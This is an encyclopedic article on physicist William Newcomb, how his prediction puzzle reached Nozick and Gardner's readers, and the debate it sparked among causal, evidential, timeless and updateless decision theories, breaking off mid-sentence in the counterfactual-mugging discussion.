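# William Newcomb and the origin of Newcomb's problem

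## William Newcomb and how his puzzle reached the public

William A. Newcomb (1927–1999) was an American theoretical physicist who worked on plasmas, the hot ionised gases that fusion researchers try to confine with magnetic fields. Outside that field, people know him for a puzzle about choice and prediction that he devised in 1960 but never published. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle, known as Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's paradox, in 1969, and Martin Gardner introduced it to general readers in his *Scientific American* column in 1973. The puzzle belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when the results of an act are uncertain. Decision theorists still study it because two rules of choice that most people readily accept lead to opposite answers.

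### The problem

Two boxes stand on a table. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). A being with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices has already predicted yours. If it expected you to take only the second box, it put the million inside. If it expected you to take both, it left the second box empty.

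Nozick called the forecaster "the Being", but later writers mostly say "the Predictor". In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 guest column for Gardner, Nozick suggested picturing a graduate student from another planet who scans human brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. He also kept you from getting around the prediction by choosing at random. If the Predictor expects you to leave the choice to a coin or some other random event, the second box stays empty. You know all these rules, and the Predictor knows that you know them. The Predictor is highly reliable but need not be infallible.

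The possible winnings are these:

| | The million is in the second box | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The case for two-boxing rests on the dominance principle, which is to choose the act that does better than the alternative in every possible state of the world. The Predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) illustrates this with glass-backed boxes and your wife seated on the far side of the table, where she can see what they hold and wants you to take both whatever she sees.

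The case for one-boxing rests on expected utility, which is the value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here it helps to sort the same four sums by whether the Predictor got you right:

| | The prediction is correct | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Neither act now has the better payoff in both columns, so dominance can't decide between them. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

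The Predictor need not be anywhere near that good. Write *p* for the probability that it predicts correctly. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when

1,000,000*p* > 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. Anything better than 50.05% is enough, barely more than a coin toss. The threshold is so low because the sure prize is so small beside the uncertain one. It does depend on treating each extra dollar as equally valuable, as Nozick pointed out, and a person who cares much more about the first thousand than about the last would have a different cutoff.

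### Newcomb's work in physics

Newcomb received his doctorate from Cornell in 1952 and joined the University of California's laboratory at Livermore around 1955, according to TU Delft's lecture slides *Newcomb's Problem of Free Will* (2010). From 1971 he also taught as an adjunct professor in UC Davis's applied science department at Livermore.

In 1960, the year of the puzzle, Newcomb published a paper that plasma physicists still teach. A pinch is a column of plasma carrying an electric current, whose magnetic field squeezes the column inwards. Pinches tend to buckle sideways or neck in like a string of sausages, which lets the plasma escape. In *Hydromagnetic Stability of a Diffuse Linear Pinch*, Newcomb treated a straight column with the current spread through its body and derived necessary and sufficient conditions for stability, so that a column holds its shape against small disturbances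 if and only if it meets them. He used the energy principle, by which a plasma is stable if no small displacement would lower its energy. He let the magnetic field vary freely with distance from the axis, so other people could apply the test to fields he had never considered. *Suydam and Mercier*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, counts the paper among the classics of the subject because it supplied a general framework where others had computed single thresholds. By 1972 physicists were using his method to check the Soviet T-3 tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device, and it passed the test.

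Newcomb later worked on magnetic mirrors, machines that hold plasma in a tube-shaped magnetic field. The field is stronger at the ends, which turns escaping particles back towards the middle. His main papers on their theory date from 1973 and 1981.

A 1970 paper by Newcomb, Gregory Benford and David Book comes closer to the theme of the puzzle. They examined tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. If relativity holds, anyone who could signal with tachyons could send a message into the past, and they called the imaginary device for doing so a "tachyonic antitelephone". Some physicists had hoped to remove the resulting paradoxes by redescribing a signal sent backwards in time as an ordinary signal travelling the other way. Newcomb and his co-authors proved that this could not remove the paradoxes. Wolpert and Benford (2010) recall the proof in a footnote to *What does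 Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, and add that time travel and puzzles like Newcomb's are intertwined. That may be so, but the antitelephone came ten years after Newcomb's problem, and there is no record of one having led to the other.

### From Livermore to Nozick

Newcomb was thinking about the prisoner's dilemma when he hit on the puzzle, according to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), a chapter in a French-language book on Gardner. In that dilemma two suspects each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, and yet both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. The family resemblance is plain enough: dominance reasoning again leads people to an outcome they would rather have avoided. (The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the dilemma simply is a Newcomb problem.)

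The puzzle then spread by conversation. Newcomb's friend Martin David Kruskal, of Princeton's Department of Astrophysical Sciences, had also published on the stability of confined plasmas. In 1963 he told the problem to Nozick, who was finishing his doctorate in philosophy at Princeton. They were at what Slate describes as a cocktail party and Nozick as "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick discussed the problem that year with Kruskal, Newcomb and the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. His dissertation of the same year already set out the conflict between dominance and expected utility, and suggested a way to reconcile them, with some reservations because of Newcomb's example.

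Nozick published his essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", six years later, in a 1969 volume honouring the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. (He later gave the date as 1970.) He opened by doubting whether he was entitled to present a problem that another man had constructed and that he had not solved to his own satisfaction. "It is a beautiful problem," he wrote. "I wish it were mine." He hoped somebody would send him a solution so that he could stop thinking about it.

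Nozick had by then tried the puzzle on many friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, and many on each side thought the other side was "just being silly". Nozick favored taking both boxes, though without much enthusiasm. The first prominent reply, by Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit in 1972, urged readers to take one box and "join the millionaire's club". They conceded that the choice does not cause the money to be there, but argued that one-boxing and the million go together so reliably that a player has no better strategy than to act as if it did.

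### Gardner's column and the letters

Two of Martin Gardner's "Mathematical Games" columns in *Scientific American* covered Newcomb's paradox, and the magazine's list of his columns dates them to July 1973 and March 1974. In the first, Gardner set out the problem, Nozick's answer and the reply by Bar-Hillel and Margalit, and ended by wondering whether either camp had done more than repeat its case "loudly and slowly". Gardner (1986) recalls in *Knotted Doughnuts and Other Mathematical Entertainments* that he took the many letters from readers to Harvard in a large carton, had lunch with Nozick and left the carton on his desk. Nozick read more than 650 pages of correspondence, and the March 1974 column is his report on it.

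Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking only the second box and 37 favoured taking both. Five writers recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the problem's conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four held that the Predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a logical contradiction. So 60% of the writers were one-boxers and 25% were two-boxers, whereas Nozick's friends and students had split evenly. The tally is poor evidence of what the general public would do, because it counts only people who felt strongly enough to write to a magazine.

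Slate infers from these numbers that a forecaster who always predicted one-boxing would be right about 70% of the time with the readers who picked a side. That is far above the 50.05% threshold, but it would still be better to take both boxes from such a forecaster, since it fills the second box for everybody and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000. The threshold assumes that the Predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of player, whereas this one is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. The expected-payoff argument for taking one box requires the million to be more likely to be there for one-boxers than for two-boxers, by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and overall accuracy does not guarantee that difference.

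Many one-boxers answered the dominance argument by saying that the predictor would have foreseen the choice of anyone persuaded by it, who would then get only $1,000. Nozick thought this reply misunderstood the two-boxers, who fully expect to leave with $1,000 and still think that taking both boxes is right. Several of them lamented in their letters that rational people would end up poorer than irrational ones, but they did not change their minds. Stephen Weiss of West Virginia proposed a compromise, with one rule maximising expectation and the other maximising "correct decision". Nozick asked why the correct decision should not be the one with the higher expectation.

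Other correspondents questioned the premise that the contents of the box are already settled. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia, compared the closed box to an electron in the two-slit experiment, which on the usual account doesn't definitely pass through either slit until someone measures it. Nozick replied by making the far side of the box transparent and having somebody stare into it for a week beforehand. This removes the quantum doubt, but the choice still looks just as hard.

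Many readers raised the more technical objection that dominance is a safe guide only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts, and whether the million is in the box is far from independent of what you do. Nozick had formulated this position in his essay and rejected it, using the case of a man whose choice of career is evidence about whether he inherited a disease but cannot affect whether he inherited it. He argued that what counts is whether the act influences the state, and that merely changing our estimate of the state is not enough. He added that a clear case cannot by itself settle an unclear one, since whatever makes the second case unclear may also be a reason to decide it differently.

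Two-boxers made almost no effort to explain where one-boxers had gone wrong. Nozick found one exception, the economist William Bamberger, who wrote that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people when they should compare the payoffs available to a single person. Bamberger identifies a specific error, but he doesn't settle which probabilities that person should use, which was the original dispute.

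Some readers said their choice would depend on when the Predictor made its forecast. If it did so after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box, and a few hoped to switch to both at the last moment. Nozick remarked that they gave the Predictor too little credit. Others proposed ways to avoid the dilemma. The editor of *American Legion Magazine* imagined a contestant with a device for scanning the boxes. A Californian suggested selling the contents of whatever you were about to choose to a bystander for $10,000.

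The best-known letter came from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who would take both boxes "without hesitation". Asimov called himself a determinist, but thought that any human being worthy of the name would prefer free will if it could exist. He took the Predictor to be God. If the second box were empty, he would have given up a million dollars for "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty". If it were full, he would have the million and a proof that God is not omniscient. In his view, someone who takes only the second box gets the money but shows himself willing to be a slave for it. This differs from the dominance argument because Asimov values defiance as well as the money. Nozick noticed that nobody had written in with the equally good argument that by taking only the second box, you either get $1 million or show that the Predictor is fallible.

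Critics gave two kinds of reason for calling the set-up impossible. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, objected that the Predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach your eyes before you chose, and would need to gather information faster than light. This objection is much weaker against a merely good Predictor than against a perfect one. Others held that predictable decisions cannot be free, so a problem that assumes both a reliable Predictor and a genuine choice contradicts itself. Nozick found this "a hard argument to drive through", since choices seem to be what the Predictor predicts. He added that predictability and determinism are not the same thing. Events might follow fixed laws that nobody could use to compute them in advance.

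Gardner eventually sided with the sceptics. In the 1986 book he maintained that a Predictor accurate even 51% of the time forces a contradiction and therefore cannot exist, much like the barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. Faced with the boxes, he would suspect a hoax or a badly run experiment and take both. But an accuracy of 51% is hardly supernatural, and his own illustration undermines his argument. If a superbeing tells you that you will take off your shoes before bed on Thursday, you can prove it wrong by keeping them on. Gardner grants that "there is no problem" if the superbeing keeps the forecast to itself, as Newcomb's Predictor does until you have chosen.

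Nozick did not think the letters had settled the problem, and he complained that they had started him thinking about it again. He returned to it in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the last of three treatments listed in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008). By then he had decided that both arguments deserve some weight. He observed that even resolute two-boxers will take one box if the sure prize is cut to $1, and that nearly all one-boxers will take both if it is raised to $900,000. The second shift is more telling because one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $990,000 to $910,000, against a Predictor who is right 99% of the time. One-boxers who switch are therefore not only maximizing expected dollars. They may be influenced by the dominance argument, as Nozick supposed, or they may just prefer a guaranteed $900,000 to a small risk of getting nothing.

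### Newcomb's own answer

Newcomb published nothing on the puzzle, so his opinion survives only in other people's reports, which agree that he would take only the second box. Gardner's 1973 column, which appeared in Newcomb's lifetime, lists him and Kruskal among the one-boxers. Benford, who wrote several papers with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him, says the same and gives Newcomb's reason, that he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Wolpert and Benford, who think the problem conflates two incompatible games, also say that Newcomb invented it to test his own ideas and did not insist on a perfect Predictor.

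Newcomb seems to have seen a problem with one defense that one-boxers might give, that their choice reaches back in time and causes the million to be there. He devised a variant to show the problem. Both boxes are transparent. The first holds the usual $1,000, and the second holds a slip of paper with a fairly large whole number on it. You get $1 million if the number is prime, but you may not test it until you have chosen. The Predictor wrote down a prime if it expected you to take only the second box, and a composite number if it expected you to take both. Your choice cannot turn a composite number into a prime. Gardner noted that any mathematical statement could replace the number, provided that someone could settle it and that you did not try to until after choosing.

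Nozick was unimpressed and replied that a believer in backward causation need not hold that your choice makes any number prime, only that it affects which number the Predictor wrote down. That answers the difficulty as Newcomb is reported to have put it. Still, the variant makes the believer's position more uncomfortable than the original did. With closed boxes, the player cannot see the supposed backward effect until after choosing. In the variant, the player can already see the number and has to suppose that a decision not yet made caused the Predictor to write it.

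## The split between causal and evidential decision theory

Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail his exam, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. One repair, familiar from the readers' letters, is to use dominance only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Everywhere else, you compute expected utility by weighting each outcome by the probability of its state given the act. Most philosophers in 1969 knew this kind of expected utility from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Under this rule, the student should study, but Nozick rejected the rule because of a case in which hardly anyone would follow it.

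### Nozick's inherited disease

A man knows that his father is either S or T, but not which. S died in his thirties of a painful disease and was certain to pass on the gene for it, while T did not have the gene. The gene also gives people a bent for scholarship. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be slightly happier as an academic whether or not he dies young. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, sets out the values of the four outcomes:

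| | S is his father | T is his father |
|---|---|---|
| Academic life | −20 | 100 |
| Baseball | −25 | 95 |

Suppose, for illustration, that the choice of career is a 90% reliable sign of who the father is. The conditional expected utilities are then:

Academic life: 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8

Baseball: 0.1 × (−25) + 0.9 × 95 = 83

Baseball has the higher expected utility by 91 points, although the academic life is better by 5 points whoever the father is. In his guest column for Gardner, Nozick called the reasoning that leads to baseball "perfectly wild". Choosing baseball would be favorable evidence about who the man's father is, but it would not change who his father is.

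Nozick thought that the man may ignore the correlation because his choice doesn't influence his parentage, not because his parentage was settled long ago. Suppose the Predictor makes its forecast, you choose, and only then does someone fill the second box according to the forecast. The money now arrives after your choice, but your choice still has no effect on it. Nozick therefore held that you should go by conditional expected utility when the act influences the state, as with the student, and take the dominant act when it doesn't, however strong the correlation.

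Schmidtz and Wright explain that people easily miss the distinction because a correlation between an act and an outcome is normally a sign of influence, and it loses its relevance only when we know that the act has no influence on the outcome. They add that a player who can't rule out some influence on the prediction has reason to take one box. So the case for two-boxing depends on the player really believing that the choice doesn't affect what the boxes contain.

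Nozick made one exception. If the Predictor works by looking into the future, so that it is no likelier to be wrong than a bystander who watches you open the box, "then there is no problem" and you take only the second box. The exception applies because such a Predictor responds to your choice, whereas one that scans your brain beforehand responds to the state of your brain. Craig, who has God in mind as the Predictor, denies that foreseeing a choice requires backward causation. He argues that your choice makes a statement about the future true, and an omniscient being knows every true statement.

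Some one-boxers think that perfect accuracy is enough to justify taking one box, however the Predictor achieves it, because the player is then choosing between $1 million and $1,000. The causal theorist Howard Sobel disagreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the causal view, a player who takes one box is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both. The one-boxer can answer that nobody ever leaves a perfect Predictor with $1,001,000, so the two sides disagree about whether an outcome that never happens can count against taking one box.

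### The causal theory

Causal decision theory goes back to a letter of 21 May 1972, in which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker told David Lewis how expected utility could be made to agree with dominance. In *Letter to David Lewis*, Stalnaker (1980) proposed replacing the probability of the state given the act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain." He reasoned that a person choosing between acts wants to compare what would happen after each. An act can be evidence for a good state of affairs without contributing to it, and "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason to act, because the act would change the evidence while the person knew that the facts stayed the same.

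Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978 and gave the two quantities separate names. An act's *value* (V) measures how welcome the news would be that you had done it. Its *utility* (U) measures how effective it would be in getting you what you want. For an act A and possible states S, the formulas are:

*V*(A) = Σ *P*(S given A) × *D*(A and S)

*U*(A) = Σ *P*(if I did A, S would obtain) × *D*(A and S)

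*D* is the desirability of an outcome, and Σ sums the results over all the states. Under evidential decision theory you should maximise V, and under causal decision theory you should maximise U. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst calls using such conditionals a now standard way to formulate the causal theory.

If the Predictor is right 90% of the time about each kind of player, the first formula gives:

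*V*(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

*V*(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For the second, let *m* be your probability that the million is in the second box. Your choice cannot affect the contents, so the million would be there with probability *m* if you took one box, and with the same probability if you took both:

*U*(one box) = $1,000,000*m*

*U*(both boxes) = $1,001,000*m* + $1,000(1 − *m*) = $1,000,000*m* + $1,000

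Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *m* is, so the Predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. Nor does it matter how the outcomes are sorted. If they are sorted by whether the Predictor was right, neither act dominates, but the formula still gives the same totals, because "if I took both boxes, the Predictor would turn out to be right" is true exactly when the Predictor has forecast two-boxing.

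A conditional such as "if I tossed this coin, it would land heads" may be neither true nor false, which is a problem for a theory that needs its probability. Lewis's version, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), avoids such conditionals. He divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. You average the desirability of the act over these hypotheses, weighting each by how likely you think it is. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses that matter are that you get the million whatever you do and that you miss it whatever you do. Taking both boxes is again better, by $1,000. Lewis granted that the non-causal theory is simpler, but held that it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

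The causal theory can also separate the causal part of a correlation from the rest, which neither dominance nor conditional probability can do. Stalnaker imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a single genetic disposition leads people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Only the first possibility gives him a reason not to smoke. The probability of cancer given that he smokes reflects both possibilities, but the probability that he would get cancer if he smoked leaves out the correlation due to the genetic disposition.

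Stalnaker accepted that a two-boxer should bet on having missed the million and that a one-boxer should bet on having won it. He thought this gave the two-boxer no reason for regret, because taking one box would have changed the fair odds on the bet but not what was in the box.

### The evidential theory

Jeffrey's theory needs no account of causation. It treats choosing as making some proposition true, and the desirability of an act is the utility you expect on the supposition that it is true. His later chapter *Decision* points out that the same scale ranks things nobody controls, such as a sunny day tomorrow. Jeffrey's formula gives the same result however you divide up the states, whereas Lewis has to begin with the right division.

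Jeffrey did not defend one-boxing, however. Brian Skyrms, another founder of the causal theory, recalls in his preface to the 2016 edition of a book by Ellery Eells that Jeffrey thought causal decision theory gave the right answer. In *Decision* Jeffrey goes further and doubts that Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all, because it tells the player too much. Suppose you know that the Predictor is right about 90% of two-boxers and 90% of one-boxers, and also that 90% of the people it expects to take both boxes do so. These three figures are consistent only if you are exactly as likely to take both boxes as to take one. Deliberation should change that probability, so at least one of the figures must change as you make up your mind. Jeffrey compared the puzzle to Escher's endless staircase, where each step looks sound but the whole is impossible. You can avoid the inconsistency by leaving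 out the third figure, but you would still have to explain why the Predictor's accuracy should look the same to you at the end of your deliberation as at the start.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit, who defended one-boxing, also held that such a Predictor would be evidence against free choice. In a passage that Craig quotes, they write that "the illusion of free choice remains" and that one has to behave as if the choice were free. If they are right, the dominance argument compares options that the player doesn't have. But then it is also unclear what advising the player to take one box could accomplish.

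Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, admitted that familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute, because the two theories agree about them, so he argued against the causal theory on general grounds. He objected that it is relatively complex, is arbitrarily biased about time, and allows situations in which every act is irrational. It also separates what you ought to do from what you ought to hope for, since a causal theorist takes both boxes but would be delighted to learn that he had taken only one. Causal theorists can accept this last point, because the man choosing a career would also be glad to find himself playing baseball.

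Arif Ahmed made a book-length case for the evidential view in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He holds that an act's practical importance lies wholly in what it is evidence for, and that we should leave causation out unless including it leads to better decisions. His paper *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues from determinism, the thesis that the distant past and the laws of nature together fix what you will do. The book has a bet that shows why determinism makes trouble. You must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2:

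| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

You can't affect the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more either way, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But if you take Bet 1, the proposition is certain to be false and you lose $1, while if you take Bet 2, you win $1. The example needs a player who is nearly certain of determinism, but causal theorists can hardly dismiss it as far-fetched while drawing lessons from Newcomb's Predictor. Some of Ahmed's other objections depend on judging a whole sequence of choices together. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a person directly controls only the present choice, so we should judge choices one at a time.

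In 1981, Terry Horgan tried to defend one-boxing using the same kind of conditional that causal theorists use, about what would happen if you made a given choice. To decide what would happen if you took both boxes, you consider the possible world most like ours in which you do. Lewis held that this world shares our past, including the contents of the box. Horgan replied that similarity between worlds is vague, and that what we hold fixed should depend on our purpose. He argued that because you are virtually certain the Predictor has forecast your choice correctly, worlds where it errs are irrelevant to your decision. The relevant world therefore has a slightly different past, in which the Predictor foresaw two-boxing and left the box empty. In Craig's account, Lewis's side has no matching argument and can only appeal again to the intuition that the contents would be the same either way.

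But Horgan's rule applies too broadly. If careers were a near-perfect guide to parentage, Nozick's man could use it to say that T would have been his father if he had played baseball. One-boxers who find that reasoning wild need another way to distinguish his case from Newcomb's problem.

### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists can answer the disease cases without bringing causation into the rule of choice. They argue that the gene would presumably lead a man to choose graduate school by giving him a taste for scholarship, which he could notice before choosing. Once he has noticed this inclination, or "tickle", he already has whatever evidence about his father the choice could give him. Choosing baseball would then be no better news than choosing graduate school, so he can follow his preference. Nozick had noticed this weakness in his own example, and admitted that preferring the academic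 life ought to be as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it.

*Decision* gives a numerical example of a similar case. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher had urged people to consider whether a gene might dispose its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Suppose that smokers with the bad version of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, compared with 50% and 1% for those with the good version. A smoker who thinks it 30% likely that he has the bad version will associate continuing with a 9.3% risk of cancer and quitting with a 2.5% risk. Quitting then scores 1.8 points higher on Jeffrey's scale of desirability. If he learns which version he has, his risk is the same whether he quits or not, and continuing scores higher, by 4.2 points with the bad version and 4.96 with the good one. Under the evidential formula, the better choice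 changes from quitting to continuing simply because he knows more. But this requires him to know which version he has, and a craving may be only a rough guide to that.

Eells generalised the defence in the early 1980s. He assumed that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only through that person's beliefs and desires. Someone who knows their own beliefs and desires has what he called a "metatickle", and their act gives them no further evidence about S. If T is the metatickle, *P*(S given A and T) = *P*(S given T), so V and U agree.

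This argument applies to Newcomb's problem as well as to the disease cases, so Eells's evidential player takes both boxes. Eells wanted that result, but an evidential theorist who favours one-boxing cannot accept it. Such a theorist has to say that, after introspection, your choice gives no further evidence about whether you have the disease but still gives some about what the Predictor predicted, perhaps because the Predictor knows more about how you decide than you do.

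Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, whose choices may have sources besides their beliefs and desires, or who can't tell how strong their beliefs and desires are. Horwich added that a person might know his beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce his choice. Sobel complained that even when the evidential theory reaches the right answer in this way, it does so for the wrong reason.

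Skyrms found a different difficulty by modelling deliberation as a process. Huttegger (2023) reconstructs the model in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The player keeps shifting towards whichever act currently has the higher V. While he is undecided, his act is strongly correlated with the contents, so at first he usually shifts towards one-boxing. The correlation shrinks to nothing as he becomes sure what he will do, and the two acts tie once the million is only a tenth of a percentage point more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. He stops there, almost sure that he will take one box but not fully decided.

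Huttegger's remedy is to let the player go on examining his own motives even when the two options are tied. The correlation then keeps weakening, two-boxing becomes the better option, and the player ends up certain that he will take both boxes. Huttegger grants that the remedy can fail if the player thinks the Predictor has evidence about his decision-making that he cannot access himself. Huttegger calls this a peculiar position for an agent, but it is a natural belief about a Predictor as good as Newcomb's. The tickle defence therefore does more to protect evidential theory from the disease cases than to settle which choice is rational under that theory in Newcomb's problem.

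### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

The prisoner's dilemma had reportedly prompted Newcomb's puzzle, and Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, restated the dilemma with Newcomb's money to show that they are the same problem. Two people, kept apart, can each take $1,000. Each also receives $1 million if and only if the other doesn't take their own $1,000. Taking the $1,000 corresponds to betraying one's partner. Each player gains $1,000 by taking it whatever the other does, but they get $1,000 each if both take it and $1 million each if neither does.

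For either player, the only difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on what the partner does rather than on a prediction. Lewis argued in steps that this difference is inessential. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction either, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could be used to make one. One such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of you in a replica of your situation and seeing whether it takes the thousand. (Functional decision theory later made this idea central.) The replica might be a computer program or a set of marks on paper, and it need not be very accurate. The most readily available replica of you is another person in the same predicament, such as your partner.

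If the argument succeeds, anyone who takes one box because the Predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a partner who thinks sufficiently alike. Lewis also treated Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma as the same problem, but he would take both boxes. He would betray his partner even if he were certain that they would decide alike, because his choice has no effect on his partner's. Leslie (1991) complained that Lewis was not swayed by the force of his own points, and used similar ones to argue for one-boxing.

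Douglas Hofstadter had argued for cooperation in *Scientific American* in 1983 because rational players can expect one another to reach the same conclusion, much as two bright children expect to get the same answer to a sum. Jeffrey objected in *Decision* that the correlation between the players' choices need not hold steady while a player makes up her mind. He thought that she lacks knowledge of the shared trait already influencing both players, and that her choice cannot change that trait.

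Lewis also used the identity to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too unlike real life, pointing out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common". Whether the two theories disagree about a particular dilemma depends partly on the payoffs. If *r* is the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger, they disagree when the average reliability of the replica exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. With Newcomb's sums, this threshold is 50.05%, so almost any resemblance between the players is enough. If betrayal gains you half as much as your partner's cooperation is worth, the threshold rises to 75%. Two strangers may well fall short of that, in which case both theories recommend betrayal.

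## Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory on LessWrong and at MIRI

Nozick had challenged one-boxers to explain how taking one box differs from choosing a career in the inherited disease case, where the choice is only a symptom of something already settled. Most two-boxers replied that there is no difference. People working on artificial intelligence answered that the Predictor's forecast depends on how you reason, while a gene does not, and they developed three related theories from that idea.

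### Programs that can rewrite themselves

Causal decision theorists already accepted that you should bind yourself to taking one box if you can do so before the Predictor examines you, because this would cause the million to be there. People find it hard to bind themselves, but a program with access to its own code can rewrite itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, pointed out that an AI built to take both boxes would therefore turn itself into a one-boxer as soon as it foresaw facing Newcomb's problem. If it couldn't foresee exactly which problem of this kind it would face, it would need a general rule that does well in all of them. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called MIRI, wrote that he had worked out such a rule but that explaining it would take a small book.

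In an example by the causal theorist James Joyce, Rachel takes the sure thousand, while Irene leaves it and gets the million. Rachel admits that she would like to be Irene's type, but says she is wishing for Irene's options and still thinks Irene chose badly. Yudkowsky replied that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice. He would sympathise with Rachel if the Predictor rewarded a gene, or rewarded people for picking whichever option comes last in the alphabet. But this Predictor responds only to what people will choose, however they arrive at it, so Rachel should "just do the act". Rachel can still answer that when they chose, Irene had a full box in front of her and she did not. The two sides disagree about whether the full box is Irene's good luck or a result of how she chooses.

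Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. People could therefore predict a program reliably. Programmers who act on forecasts of what their system will do put it in much the same position as Newcomb's player.

### Timeless decision theory

Gary Drescher had explored similar ideas in his book *Good and Real* (2006), where he gave a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, set out his own theory at length and began from Nozick's challenge. He used an invented medical case, in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. Further research shows that a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit, and that the gum itself is protective:

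| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

A causal theorist who expects to play Newcomb's game has a reason to commit to one-boxing beforehand. He has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because no commitment will change his genes. So the two cases differ even by the causal theorist's own standards, although this difference doesn't settle what he should do if he reaches the boxes without having committed himself.

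Timeless decision theory (TDT) extends the graphs that causal theorists use, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. To evaluate an act, a causal theorist sets the variable for the act and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from your state of mind to your act and to the prediction, but no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so setting the act does not change what is in the second box.

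Yudkowsky made two changes, which LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory* summarises. He added nodes for abstract computations whose results you may not know yet, such as a long sum, and he treated your decision as the result of one of these computations. In Newcomb's problem, Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* explains, this result affects both the Predictor's forecast and your act. You then choose as follows:

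1. Set the result of the computation to "one box". You take one box, and the Predictor, having worked through your reasoning, has probably put the million in it.
2. Set the result to "both boxes". You take both, and the second box is probably empty.
3. Compare the two, and do what the better result requires.

In the gum case, no arrow runs from the computation to the gene. Setting the result to "chew" changes what you do and how well protected you are, but not your genes, so you chew. The same procedure leads you to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with someone who reasons just as you do.

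The procedure does not require a signal to travel back in time. The two computations don't need a common cause either. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that calculators built by humans and by aliens on opposite sides of the universe would still give the same answer to the same sum.

### Updateless decision theory

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, and it became the main place for discussing these theories. A problem posed there in its first weeks showed that a timeless theory might not be enough. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagined that Omega, LessWrong's usual name for the Predictor, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega is honest, you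 had no warning, and you will never meet it again.

Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

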